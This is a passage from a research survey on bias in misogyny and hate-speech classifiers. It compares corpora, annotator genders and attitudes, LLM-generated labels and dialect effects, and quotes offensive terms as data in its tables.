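| Skewed words, with the harmful share of texts containing them | "bitch" 81%, "hoe" 79%, "suck" 83%, "shut" 88%, "lil" 79% | "homosexual" 90%, "army" 80%, "bitch" 74%, "bastard" 87%, "randi" 86% | "female" 89%, "vagina" 100%, "pussy" 98%, "dick" 84%, "fat" 82% |
| Highest one-word scores | "bitch" 1.00, "whore" 1.00, "female" 0.92, "vagina" 0.91, "lady" 0.91 | "bitch" 1.00, "randi" 0.98, "madarchod" 0.87, "homosexual" 0.87, "kutiya" 0.77 | "female" 1.00, "pussy" 1.00, "vagina" 1.00, "woman" 1.00, "lesbian" 0.99 |

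The shares in the first row are recalculated because the published percentages for the two classes do not add up to 100. The published percentages seem to be the number of texts divided by the number of times the word occurs. The scores in the second row come from a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the texts. A score of 1.00 for "woman" means that practically every tree gives the word alone a probability of 1 of being misogynistic.

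The TRAC-2 classifier gives its highest scores to insults, three of them in Hindi, and to "homosexual", which fits a label that includes homophobia. None of its top five is an ordinary word for women. The Urban Dictionary classifier scores "woman" and "female" as high as crude sexual terms, and the EVALITA classifier scores "female" and "lady" nearly as high as "whore". Godoy and Tommasel published only the top five words per corpus, so we don't know how the TRAC-2 and EVALITA classifiers score "woman", which would have been the cleanest comparison.

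Both measures have limits. One scores each word alone, but real posts are rarely one word long, and a word may matter much less with others around it. The corpus measure ignores the base rate. If 40% of the TRAC-2 comments containing a word were in the harmful class, those comments would be more than five times as likely to be harmful as the average comment, but the word would not make the list because most of its comments are harmless.

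Badjatiya and colleagues had also found that the suspect words varied by corpus. They trained the same type of neural network on Wikipedia comments and on tweets. The network gave its highest one-word scores to words like "pissed", "gotta" and "sexist" after training on Wikipedia, and to "feelin", "clap" and "lovin" after training on the tweets. Few of these words name a group. In another of their examples, "kat is a woman" scored 0.63 and "alice is a woman" 0.23, so a template that varied only the gender word would have missed the effect of the name.

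### False-positive rates from three different tests

Godoy and Tommasel tested each classifier on held-out texts from its own corpus. The counts below, and the false-negative rates, follow from the scores they published for the random forest:

| | EVALITA tweets | TRAC-2 comments | Urban Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 33.0% (178 of 540) | 4.4% (45 of 1,025) | 8.0% (30 of 376) |
| FNR | 44% (204 of 460) | 73% (128 of 175) | 13% (39 of 310) |
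| Macro-F1 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 89.8 |

The eightfold gap in false positive rate (FPR) between the classifiers trained on tweets and on YouTube comments doesn't measure how much more bias tweets produce, because each rate comes from a different set of harmless texts, and some sets are harder than others. The TRAC-2 classifier was also trained on few harmful comments and seldom flags anything, so it wrongly flags few harmless comments but misses nearly three-quarters of the misogyny. A neural network trained on the same comments had an FPR of 0.1%, but it flagged only two comments in the whole test set, one of them correctly.

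The English EVALITA test set is unusually hard. The best of 26 English entries reached an accuracy of 70.4%, compared with 84.4% for the best Italian one. One likely reason is that the English test and training sets contain different mixes of misogyny. Tweets asserting male superiority make up 27% of the misogynistic tweets in the test set but only 8% in the training set. The Urban Dictionary test set, by contrast, is a random part of the same collection as its training set. Even there, the FPR depends on the set-up. Lynn and colleagues' own random forest, with other settings and another split, had an FPR of 4% and an FNR of 18%.

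Comparing the corpora by FPR requires testing all three classifiers on the same harmless texts. Godoy and Tommasel did not do this, so their one-word scores are better evidence than their error rates of what each classifier learned from its corpus.

### Which words a classifier uses on real texts

Godoy and Tommasel used SHAP to see which words mattered on real texts. SHAP divides a classifier's score among the features of a text, based on the Shapley value from game theory. It calculates how much the score changes when a word becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known.

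An invented post has two words, A and B. The classifier's average score is 0.45. It rises to 0.85 if only A is known, to 0.55 if only B is known, and to 0.90 if both are. A adds 0.40 if it becomes known first and 0.35 if it becomes known second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.375. B adds 0.10 or 0.05, so its SHAP value is 0.075. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.45 to 0.90. An absent word can also have a SHAP value, since the lack of an expected insult may lower the score.

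For the EVALITA classifier, the words with the largest average effects included "bitch", "women", "fuck" and "pussy". "Bitch" was the only word in the EVALITA top five on all three measures. For the TRAC-2 classifier, the words with the largest average effects were "fuck", "homosexual", "bitch", "rape" and "gay". For the Urban Dictionary classifier, "vagina", "female", "woman" and "pussy" raised the score, and "people" lowered it.

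The three methods disagree partly because they measure different things. SHAP's ranking favours words that come up often, so "women" can rank high with a modest effect per tweet, while a rare word with a one-word score of 0.91 drops out. The classifier may also ignore a skewed word if another carries the same information. This could explain "army" in TRAC-2. If it mostly occurs in comments that also contain "homosexual", perhaps under one video about gay soldiers, the trees can classify nearly as well using only "homosexual". Godoy and Tommasel conclude that neither the corpus nor the output is enough to identify a biased word. SHAP is not enough either, because it shows that a classifier relies on "bitch" but not whether that reliance is justified.

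They therefore retrained the random forest without each of these words in turn and compared three kinds of AUC. Subgroup AUC covers only texts that contain the word. BPSN AUC, introduced earlier, falls when harmless texts with the word outrank harmful texts without it. BNSP AUC is the reverse, and falls when harmful texts with the word score below harmless texts without it. These are four of the results, before and after removal:

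| Word removed | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bitch" (EVALITA) | 0.523 → 0.550 | 0.612 → 0.567 | 0.774 → 0.657 |
| "women" (EVALITA) | 0.610 → 0.565 | 0.613 → 0.599 | 0.607 → 0.511 |
| "gay" (TRAC-2) | 0.559 → 0.606 | 0.615 → 0.627 | 0.587 → 0.632 |
| "woman" (Urban Dictionary) | 0.808 → 0.767 | 0.896 → 0.869 | 0.932 → 0.777 |

Removing "gay" improved the TRAC-2 classifier on every measure, so the word had been hurting its performance. The EVALITA classifier lost a useful clue when "bitch" was removed. Surprisingly, removing "woman" slightly lowered the BPSN AUC on the Urban Dictionary definitions. The score should have risen if the word had been causing many false positives there.

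That does not show the classifier is unbiased, because its test definitions share the skew of its training data. When "woman" is removed, the classifier could also rely on other words in the definition, such as "female". It might do much worse on a website where people mention women for ordinary reasons.

### Template sentences with twelve words for women

Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, had already built a test set for the EVALITA corpus that does not share the corpus's skew. They looked up synonyms for "woman" in a thesaurus, added plurals, and dropped terms that occurred fewer than three times in the corpus, since a classifier can learn little about a word that rarely appears in its training data. They put each of the twelve remaining terms into the same patterns, such as "[identity term] should be protected" and "[identity term] should be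 killed", which gave 1,464 sentences, half of them misogynistic.

Their classifier was a small neural network on top of the Universal Sentence Encoder, a pre-trained model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. It reached 72% accuracy on the EVALITA test set, slightly better than the competition's winner. To reduce its bias, they used Dixon and colleagues' method of balancing the most skewed terms with harmless tweets, which they took from the Waseem and Hovy corpus. In one version they also matched the lengths of the tweets. As controls, they added equal numbers of randomly chosen tweets.

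| | AUC, test set | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.717 | 0.634 | 17.49 | 20.64 |
| Balancing tweets | 0.705 | 0.642 | 9.61 | 18.65 |
| Random tweets | 0.713 | 0.640 | 11.44 | 26.28 |
| Balancing tweets, matched for length | 0.700 | 0.644 | 8.80 | 12.42 |
| Random tweets, matched for length | 0.714 | 0.638 | 12.18 | 26.90 |

With balancing and length matching, FPED fell by 50% and FNED by 40%. Only these relative changes are informative because the FPED and FNED values, like those in Dixon and colleagues' results, are too large to be plain sums over the terms.

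Nozza and colleagues take this as proof that the improvement is not just due to extra data. The evidence is good for false negatives, since random tweets made FNED worse, but weaker for false positives, since random tweets alone cut FPED by 30 to 35%. The random tweets probably cut FPED because they were harmless, which made the classifier less likely to flag anything. When false-positive rates fall for every term, the gaps between them tend to shrink too. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, random additions had not helped at all. Nozza and colleagues also report that the balanced classifiers missed more misogyny. The AUC on the templates barely moved, so the classifiers remained poor at telling misogynous sentences from non-misogynous ones.

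The design is also limited because all twelve terms refer to women. FPED therefore measures whether the classifier treats "woman" differently from its synonyms, not whether it treats women differently from men. The false-positive rates for individual terms matter more here, and they fell for all twelve.

### A competition that scored bias

EVALITA adopted this kind of probe when it repeated the competition in Italian. *AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020) reports that one task in the 2020 edition ranked systems by a score that combined the AUC on real tweets with the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs for each identity term on template sentences. A team could no longer win it by accuracy on tweets alone. PoliTeam came second in this task, though its best run was only twelfth in the ordinary task, which asked systems to detect misogyny and aggressiveness.

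Four of the eight teams entered the bias task, and only Jigsaw's team explicitly tried to reduce bias. It trained its model further on sentences from Italian Wikipedia that contained identity terms, all labelled as harmless, and won with a score of 0.882. PoliTeam scored 0.818 and the organisers' simple baseline 0.602. Jigsaw's other run scored 0.649, but it is unclear from the overview whether the Wikipedia sentences were the only difference between the two runs.

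The result may overstate how well the method would work elsewhere, because the teams could prepare for the test. Jigsaw chose its sentences using identity terms supplied with the test set, and the organisers had given every team 2,014 template sentences for training. The systems still had trouble with unfamiliar words, misclassifying about 39% of the sentences about "nonna" (grandmother) and about 48% of those with two rare verbs for beating and torturing. Those errors probably come from too few examples of each word, which balancing the common terms would not fix.

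The template labels are also debatable. EVALITA lists "donne dovrebbero essere protette" ("women should be protected") as non-misogynistic, but some annotators would disagree under a definition of sexism that includes polite stereotypes.

### Group names in news articles

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) tests hate-speech classifiers on *New York Times* articles that mention groups, rather than on templates. The paper assumes that the articles contain no hate speech apart from quotations, so it counts every flag as a false positive.

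The first training corpus has 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, 8% of them labelled as hate. The second has 7,896 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, 13% of them labelled as hate. The 25 group names were picked from the words that a simple word-based classifier, trained on the Gab posts, linked most strongly to hate. They included "woman" and "women". Only ten of the 25 were also strong signs of hate in the Stormfront corpus, and neither "woman" nor "women" was among them. The Gab corpus is a random sample of posts, not the result of keyword searches, so "woman" probably became a sign of hate there because of how people on Gab write about women.

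The main classifier was BERT, a pre-trained language model that was trained further on each corpus. It wrongly flagged 22.2% of the articles after training on Gab and 7.7% after training on Stormfront. However, the Gab classifiers were tested on 12,500 articles with the 25 names, and the Stormfront classifiers on 5,000 with the ten. The simple word-based classifier also had a lower error rate after training on Gab (24.4%) than on Stormfront (33.2%), the reverse of BERT's result. The gap between the two BERT classifiers therefore cannot be attributed to the corpora alone.

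Kennedy and colleagues then tried to make BERT rely less on the names themselves. They measured the importance φ(w) of a name w by hiding it and recording how far the hate score changed, averaged over many versions of the surrounding words that a language model had generated. Then they added a term to the training penalty:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the listed names in a text, and α sets how strongly training pushes their importance towards zero. The classifier can still use a name together with its context. For comparison, the researchers also deleted the names from all texts.

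| BERT | Gab: F1 on hate | Gab: articles flagged | Stormfront: F1 on hate | Stormfront: articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Names deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

On the Gab data, deleting the names and applying the stronger penalty each cut false positives by more than half. Deletion made the classifier miss more hate, lowering recall from 66.8% to 60.1%, while the penalty raised recall to 69.4%. This suggests that the names are useful evidence in context, but cause false positives when the classifier treats them as evidence on their own.

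When BERT was trained on the Stormfront corpus, deleting group names hardly changed its false positives, and the penalty reduced them by less than the usual variation between training runs. Deletion cut the simple classifier's false positives on the same articles from 33.2% to 18.7%. The corpus links group names to hate, but BERT seems to have relied on that link much less than the simple classifier did.

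## The same comments labelled by men and by women

Comparing corpora from different websites cannot isolate the effect of the labels, because the texts differ too. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) took all the texts from one source and changed whose labels the classifiers learned from.

Binns and colleagues used 100,000 comments from the Wikipedia project that also supplied Dixon and colleagues' corpus. Ten crowd workers rated each comment on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Women made up 28.6% of the workers and men 55.6%, and the rest gave no gender or chose "other". Binns and colleagues kept only the comments that both women and men had rated. For each comment, they drew ten ratings by women at random, with repeats allowed, and averaged them. They did this ten times to produce ten sets of women's labels, then made ten sets of men's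 labels and ten mixed sets in the same way. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each of the 30 sets, using single words and word pairs as features, and tested every classifier on women's, men's and mixed labels for comments left out of its training data.

### How far the women and men differed

Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than by chance, was 0.468 among women and 0.494 among men. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, but agreement was not very high within either group.

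Women's ratings were also 0.043 points lower on average, about 1% of the length of the scale. This probably means that women found the comments slightly more toxic. *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection* (Excell and Al Moubayed, 2021) analyses ratings from the same project and gives a scale from −2 for "very toxic" to 2 for "very healthy", so a lower score means a more toxic comment. Women's scores were slightly lower there too (by 0.048), and women labelled 1.72% more comments as toxic than men did. Binns and colleagues conclude instead that women found the comments less toxic, and *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) repeats this reading.

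### The test labels mattered more than the training labels

Binns and colleagues report sensitivity, which is 1 − FNR, and specificity, which is 1 − FPR. These are averages over ten classifiers:

| Training labels | Sensitivity: women's test labels | Men's | Mixed | Specificity: women's test labels | Men's | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 0.427 | 0.467 | 0.453 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
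| Men's | 0.420 | 0.464 | 0.448 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Mixed | 0.452 | 0.498 | 0.546 | 0.968 | 0.970 | 0.953 |

Training on women's labels instead of men's raised sensitivity, the share of toxic comments found, by 0.7 points on women's test labels and by 0.3 points on men's. It also led the classifiers to wrongly flag slightly more harmless comments. Both increases would be expected if women had called more comments toxic. Whichever group supplied the training labels, sensitivity was 4.0 to 4.4 points higher on men's test labels than on women's.

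The mixed classifiers had the highest sensitivity on all three sets of test labels, but also the lowest specificity. They flagged more comments, so the higher sensitivity does not show that mixing the labels made them better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

Binns and colleagues' figures mainly show more missed toxic comments when the classifiers are tested against women's judgements, although the paper calls both kinds of classifier potentially unfair to women because of "more false positives". The classifiers trained on men's labels missed 58.0% of the comments that women found toxic and 53.6% of those that men found toxic. Their false-positive rates were 2.5% against women's judgements and 2.2% against men's.

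Are these gaps larger than the variation between runs? Binns and colleagues plot the individual runs but give no standard deviations or significance test for the error rates, and a gap of 0.3 or 0.7 points could easily be chance. Excell and Al Moubayed do give standard deviations. They trained BERT five times on women's ratings and five times on men's, using sets in which half the comments were toxic, and measured sensitivity:

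| Training ratings | Women's test ratings | Men's test ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 0.799 (SD 0.013) | 0.853 (SD 0.004) |
| Men's | 0.768 (SD 0.019) | 0.837 (SD 0.019) |

Here too, the choice of test ratings made the bigger difference, 5.5 to 6.9 points, well beyond the spread between runs. The choice of training ratings made a difference of 3.0 points on women's test ratings, larger than either standard deviation. On men's test ratings the difference was 1.6 points, within the spread of the classifiers trained on men's ratings. Excell and Al Moubayed did not report specificity, so the classifiers trained on women's ratings may simply have flagged more comments. The two training sets may also contain different comments, because the researchers sampled women's and men's ratings separately.

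Women's labels may be harder to predict partly because fewer women rated each comment. A typical comment in Binns and colleagues' data had about three ratings from women and five or six from men, and an average of ten draws from three ratings is still noisy. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Excell and Al Moubayed seem to have used individual ratings and found a similar gap. Another likely cause is that men's labels followed swear words more closely. Binns and colleagues' classifiers tended to give the most offensive terms more weight when trained on men's labels.

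Excell and Al Moubayed also trained BERT to predict from a toxic comment whether a man or a woman had rated it. It predicted "man" 67.7% of the time, although half of the ratings came from women, and it did so mostly for comments with many offensive words. BERT exaggerated a small difference between the groups. The comments that men rated toxic contained on average only 0.1 more offensive words than those that women rated toxic, and 0.28 more among the "very toxic" ones.

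### One standard or several

A classifier's error rate also depends on who labelled the test comments. The same classifiers, trained on men's labels, had a sensitivity more than four points higher when tested against men's labels than against women's.

Suppose that two of three women and one of six men call a comment toxic. A classifier that flags the comment is right according to most of the women, but wrong according to most of the men and most of the group as a whole. Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be neutral when people dispute what is acceptable. They suggest that a platform might reduce false positives if an under-represented group is leaving because too many comments are removed, and false negatives if the group is leaving because of abuse.

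There are still good reasons to use majority labels. A platform has to make one decision about each comment, a vote cancels out some careless ratings, and a single label simplifies training and testing. But a vote also treats every minority opinion as a mistake, including the opinions of people who recognise an insult because they have often been its target. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) therefore keep each annotator's label and train models to predict it. A less demanding alternative is to predict the share of annotators who would call a text toxic.

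Which approach is better depends on whether disagreement reflects real differences of view or noise, and Jiang and colleagues' data contain a lot of apparent noise. They had 43 British crowd workers relabel 1,600 texts from two corpora of sexism and misogyny, with up to 23 labels per text. Their agreement was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02). The majority of the new labels matched the original label for 70.8% of the texts. Labelling every text harmless would have matched 78%, because only 346 of the original labels were positive. The new majority labels marked 503 texts as sexist or misogynistic, 45% more than the original labels, so changing the annotators changed the base rate considerably.

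Information about the annotators brought only modest gains in predicting their individual labels. When Jiang and colleagues added a short description of each annotator's demographics and attitudes, the macro-F1 of FLAN-T5, an open language model, rose from 63.8 to 65.8, with a variation of nearly 2 points either way. The same addition lowered LLaMA 3's score from 50.3 to 43.4.

Even so, a strong practical reason to publish individual labels is that researchers can compute a majority label from them later but can't recover them from the majority label alone.

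### Attitudes and individuals rather than gender

Gender may be a poor way to divide annotators. Jiang and colleagues also gave their annotators three questionnaires and estimated how the answers related to labelling. Annotators who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, which involves cultural conservatism and traditionalism, had about 14 times the odds of labelling a text as sexist that moderate scorers had. The odds were about 0.18 times those of moderate scorers for annotators who scored high on support for hierarchies between social groups, and 0.21 times for those who scored high on hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminist changes unfairly disadvantage men. Men had about three times the odds of women, but this difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

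The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because only 43 people took part. The result for authoritarianism is also odd, because annotators with very high scores did not differ significantly from moderate ones. The finding that annotators with hostile attitudes were more lenient is more believable, because *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had already found that annotators with racist beliefs were more lenient towards anti-Black language.

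Results for gender were similar in a larger dataset. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed sexism labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets from EXIST 2024, a competition in detecting sexism. Six people from a pool of 725 had labelled each tweet. After allowing for differences between tweets and between individual annotators, the study found no significant effect of gender or age, though some differences by region and education remained.

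They conclude that the tweets explain 92% of the variation in labels and that demographics explain at most the remaining 8%, but their own estimates suggest that tweets account for about 79% and individual annotators for 13%. The variance is 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language, and a model of this kind has a fixed residual variance of π²/3 = 3.29. The first three add up to 39.56, which is 92.3% of the total of 42.85. So the 92% includes differences between annotators, and the 8% is the residual, not the effect of demographics. Gender and age hardly predict how annotators differ.

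### Stereotypes from annotators to classifiers

Annotators may also apply different standards to different targets. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) examines whether stereotypes influence individual labels, majority labels and a classifier's errors.

In the first study, 857 American adults rated eight groups, including women, Muslims and liberals, on warmth and competence. They then labelled 56 Gab posts about these groups, all of which the original annotators had disagreed on. For each extra point they gave a group for competence on an eight-point scale, participants applied 3% more hate labels to posts about that group, and their odds of disagreeing with others fell by 25%. The full seven-point range would mean only about 23% more hate labels. Perceived warmth had no significant effect.

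The second stage used the majority labels from 18 trained annotators for 27,665 Gab posts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes by how close a group's name was to words for competence or warmth in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. "Man" was the closest name to competence, with a similarity of 0.22. Each 0.1 increase in similarity to competence was associated with about 41% lower odds of annotator disagreement and 54% lower odds of a hate label.

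The effect on disagreement matches the first stage, but the effect on hate labels is reversed. Survey participants labelled more posts as hate when they thought the group was competent, while posts in the corpus about "competent" groups had fewer hate labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that the trained annotators, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, were more alert to attacks on marginalised groups. They also offer the simpler explanation that Gab users may post more hate about groups they consider incompetent. The survey had seven posts about each group, but the corpus was not balanced this way.

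In the third stage, they trained each of three types of classifier 100 times on random parts of the corpus. A one-point increase in competence went with 20% fewer false positives for BERT, 14% fewer for RoBERTa and 9% fewer for a simpler word-based classifier. A point is presumably one standard deviation, since the raw similarities are so small. As competence increased, false negatives fell for BERT and the word-based classifier but rose for RoBERTa.

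In this corpus, the classifiers made more false positives about groups with unfavourable stereotypes, but the experiment does not show that annotators' stereotypes caused these errors. If Gab users write more hate about some groups, a classifier can learn to treat those groups' names as signs of hate even if the labels are fair. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train the same classifier on labels from annotators with different stereotypes, as Binns and colleagues did with labels from men and from women.

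### Labels from language models

Some researchers now use language models to write labels or help write them, as in a corpus of Polish comments. Mohammadi and colleagues tested how well this works on 692 of the EXIST tweets. They asked each model for six answers per tweet and compared its majority answer with the human majority. GPT-4o mini matched the human majority on 79% of the English tweets and 81% of the Spanish ones, while a BERT classifier trained on human labels reached 77% and 79%. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

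Labels with high agreement can still contain shortcuts. In English, the words that most influenced the BERT classifier included "women", "girls", "wife" and a slur. The first three are ordinary identity terms, of the kind that caused false positives in Park and colleagues' experiments, although Mohammadi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the classifier relies on relevant content.

In *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025) asked two small models about 7,958 EXIST tweets, six times each, and correlated the share of "yes" answers with the share among human annotators. The correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.546 with women's labels and 0.520 with men's; for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, it was 0.563 and 0.543. Both models' answers were therefore slightly closer to women's labels, and the difference was about as small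 as the one between men and women in Binns and colleagues' data.

Telling a model to answer as a person of a certain gender, age or country mostly did not help. In seven of eight set-ups, the persona lowered the model's correlation with the labels of all six annotators. With gender alone, Llama's correlation fell from 0.587 to 0.413, while Gemini's rose from 0.610 to 0.623. Mohammadi and colleagues also found little benefit. Personas changed GPT-4o mini's accuracy by one point and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's F1 on Spanish tweets from 0.62 to 0.51.

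Neither team trained a classifier on the models' labels, so it is unknown how much of the slight lean towards women's judgements a classifier would learn from them. A bigger risk may be that six answers from one model are less independent than answers from six people. If the model treats "feminist" as a sign of sexism, it may do so in all six answers, and a majority vote would not correct the error.

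## Five corpora tested on the same tweets in two dialects

A classifier can also react to how a post is written, even if the post names no group. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested this with African-American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar that many but not all African Americans use, as do some other people. They trained the same type of classifier on five corpora of tweets, then ran all five classifiers on one set of tweets, some in language typical of African Americans and some in language typical of white Americans.

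Four of the five corpora have already come up: Waseem and Hovy's, Waseem's smaller set, Founta and colleagues', and the 2017 Davidson corpus. The Davidson corpus was collected by searching for tweets with terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech. Golbeck and colleagues (2017) built the fifth by searching for ten keywords and phrases linked to racism, Islamophobia, homophobia, antisemitism and sexism.

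| Corpus | Tweets | Annotators | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,849 | the researchers | racism, sexism, neither |
| Waseem | 6,909 | feminist and anti-racism activists | racism, sexism, both, neither |
| Davidson | 24,783 | crowd workers in the US | hate, offensive, neither |
| Golbeck | 20,360 | the researchers | harassment, not harassment |
| Founta | 91,951 | crowd workers | hate, abusive, spam, normal |

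The classifier was a logistic regression on single words and sequences of two or three words. Davidson and colleagues avoided pre-trained embeddings because these could have introduced bias from other text.

### Sorting the tweets by dialect

The test tweets come from a collection that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. They matched geotagged tweets with neighbourhood census figures to find the words associated with black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents. From these they built a language model that estimates how much of a tweet's language is typical of each group.

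Davidson and colleagues averaged the estimates over all of a user's tweets. They kept users whose language was at least 80% black or at least 80% white on this measure, and at most 10% Hispanic and Asian combined. This left 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. These names describe the language because the researchers didn't know the users' race.

To compare the groups they used the bootstrap, which means drawing many random samples from the same data. They drew 1,000 tweets from a group, with repeats allowed, recorded the share p that the classifier put in a class, and did this 1,000 times. The estimate for the group is the average of the 1,000 shares, and the measure of bias is

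ratio = average p for black-aligned tweets / average p for white-aligned tweets

They also ran significance tests, but with a million draws per group almost any gap is significant, so the size of the ratio is more informative. The bootstrap measures only the variation from the choice of test tweets, not how much the ratios would change if the classifiers were retrained on slightly different data.

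### The direction of the gap and its size

| Corpus | Class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| | Racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Davidson | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
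| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

With every corpus, the classifier put black-aligned tweets in each harmful class more often than white-aligned ones, except for the two racism classes, which the classifiers hardly ever used. Most of the racist tweets in the corpora with those classes are anti-Muslim, so the classifiers had few examples of anti-black language to learn from.

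The gap varied a lot between corpora. The Davidson corpus produced the largest ratios, but the Founta corpus produced a slightly larger gap in percentage points when its hate and abusive classes are combined (14.8 points, against 13.8 for Davidson's two classes). The Golbeck corpus appears mildest, but its classifier found only 19% of the harassment in its held-out tweets, which limited how large the gap in points could be.

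The results for sexism are the most surprising, because Davidson and colleagues saw no reason to expect more sexism in either group. The two classifiers with a sexism class flagged black-aligned tweets for it 1.7 and 2.0 times as often as white-aligned tweets. The higher ratio came from the corpus labelled by activists, and Davidson and colleagues doubt that these expert annotators were less biased than amateurs. The two corpora also contain different tweets, so comparing the ratios doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators.

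### Tweets that share a word

Black-aligned tweets may simply contain more of the words that the corpora tie to abuse. The n-word spelled with a final "a", which African Americans often use harmlessly, appears in about 2.25% of black-aligned and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets. "Bitch" appears in 1.7% and 0.5%. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the test on tweets that contained one of these words, with samples of 100 tweets. Each cell gives the black-aligned rate, then the white-aligned rate:

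| Corpus and class | Tweets with the n-word | Tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 14.7%, 10.0% | 96.3%, 94.4% |
| Waseem, sexism | 4.0%, 2.6% | 34.9%, 29.0% |
| Davidson, hate | 57.8%, 64.5% | 1.7%, 1.5% |
| Davidson, offensive | 41.8%, 34.7% | 98.8%, 99.1% |
| Golbeck, harassment | 8.5%, 7.8% | 9.9%, 9.1% |
| Founta, hate | 91.2%, 93.0% | 7.4%, 2.7% |
| Founta, abusive | 8.6%, 6.7% | 92.5%, 96.8% |

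(Some rates add up to slightly more than 100%, apparently because every sample counted at least one tweet per class. Rates near 1% here, and near 0.1% in the earlier table, may really be zero.)

Most of the gaps shrink, and a few reverse. Davidson and colleagues stress that the gaps tend to persist, which is true of the sexism classes. The test is less informative than it seems for the Davidson and Founta corpora, because those classifiers flag about 99% or more of the tweets with either word, whoever wrote them, and only the choice between "hate" and the milder class can still differ.

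The two tests together give a rough estimate of how much a single word contributes to the gap between the groups. The Founta classifier labels 91.2% of black-aligned tweets with the n-word as hate. These tweets make up 2.25% of the group, so they contribute 2.1 points to its hate rate of 11.1%. The same calculation for white-aligned tweets gives 0.1 points. The n-word therefore accounts for about 1.9 of the 5 points between the groups, although the classifier is no more likely to label black-aligned tweets containing it as hate than white-aligned ones. "Bitch" similarly accounts for about a third of the sexism gap with the Waseem and Hovy corpus. The rest of each gap must come from other words, and Davidson and colleagues did not investigate which ones.

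### Three objections

The dialect groups depend on a model that reads the same words as the classifiers. If swear words help to mark a tweet as black-aligned and also mark it as abusive, the sorting itself could create some of the gap. Davidson and colleagues concede this. The best reply comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, who trained neural networks on three of the corpora. They tested them on tweets sorted by inferred dialect and also on tweets whose authors had stated their race in a survey. These are the average probabilities that the networks gave to each class:

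| Corpus and class | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio | African American authors | White authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 38.7% | 18.5% | 2.1 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 1.5 |
| Founta, abusive | 24.6% | 11.4% | 2.2 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 1.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 17.5% | 8.2% | 2.1 | 10.0% | 8.4% | 1.2 |

The gaps remain but are much smaller. Some shrinkage is expected because many African Americans write few of their tweets in AAE, but overlapping cues may also have inflated the dialect gap. The sexism gap nearly disappears, so the evidence that this corpus harms African American authors as such is fairly weak.

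A more serious objection is that nobody labelled the test tweets for toxicity, so a flag is not necessarily an error. This matters most where all five classifiers show a gap between the dialects, because that gap could also come from the tweets, if the black-aligned ones contain more abuse. Differences between the classifiers must come from the corpora.

Sap and colleagues partly answer this with held-out tweets that do have labels. Their network trained on the Davidson corpus wrongly classified 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. With the Founta corpus, the false-positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned ones. The Davidson network missed more of the harmful tweets in white-aligned English, classifying 7.9% of them as harmless, against 1.1% of those in AAE.

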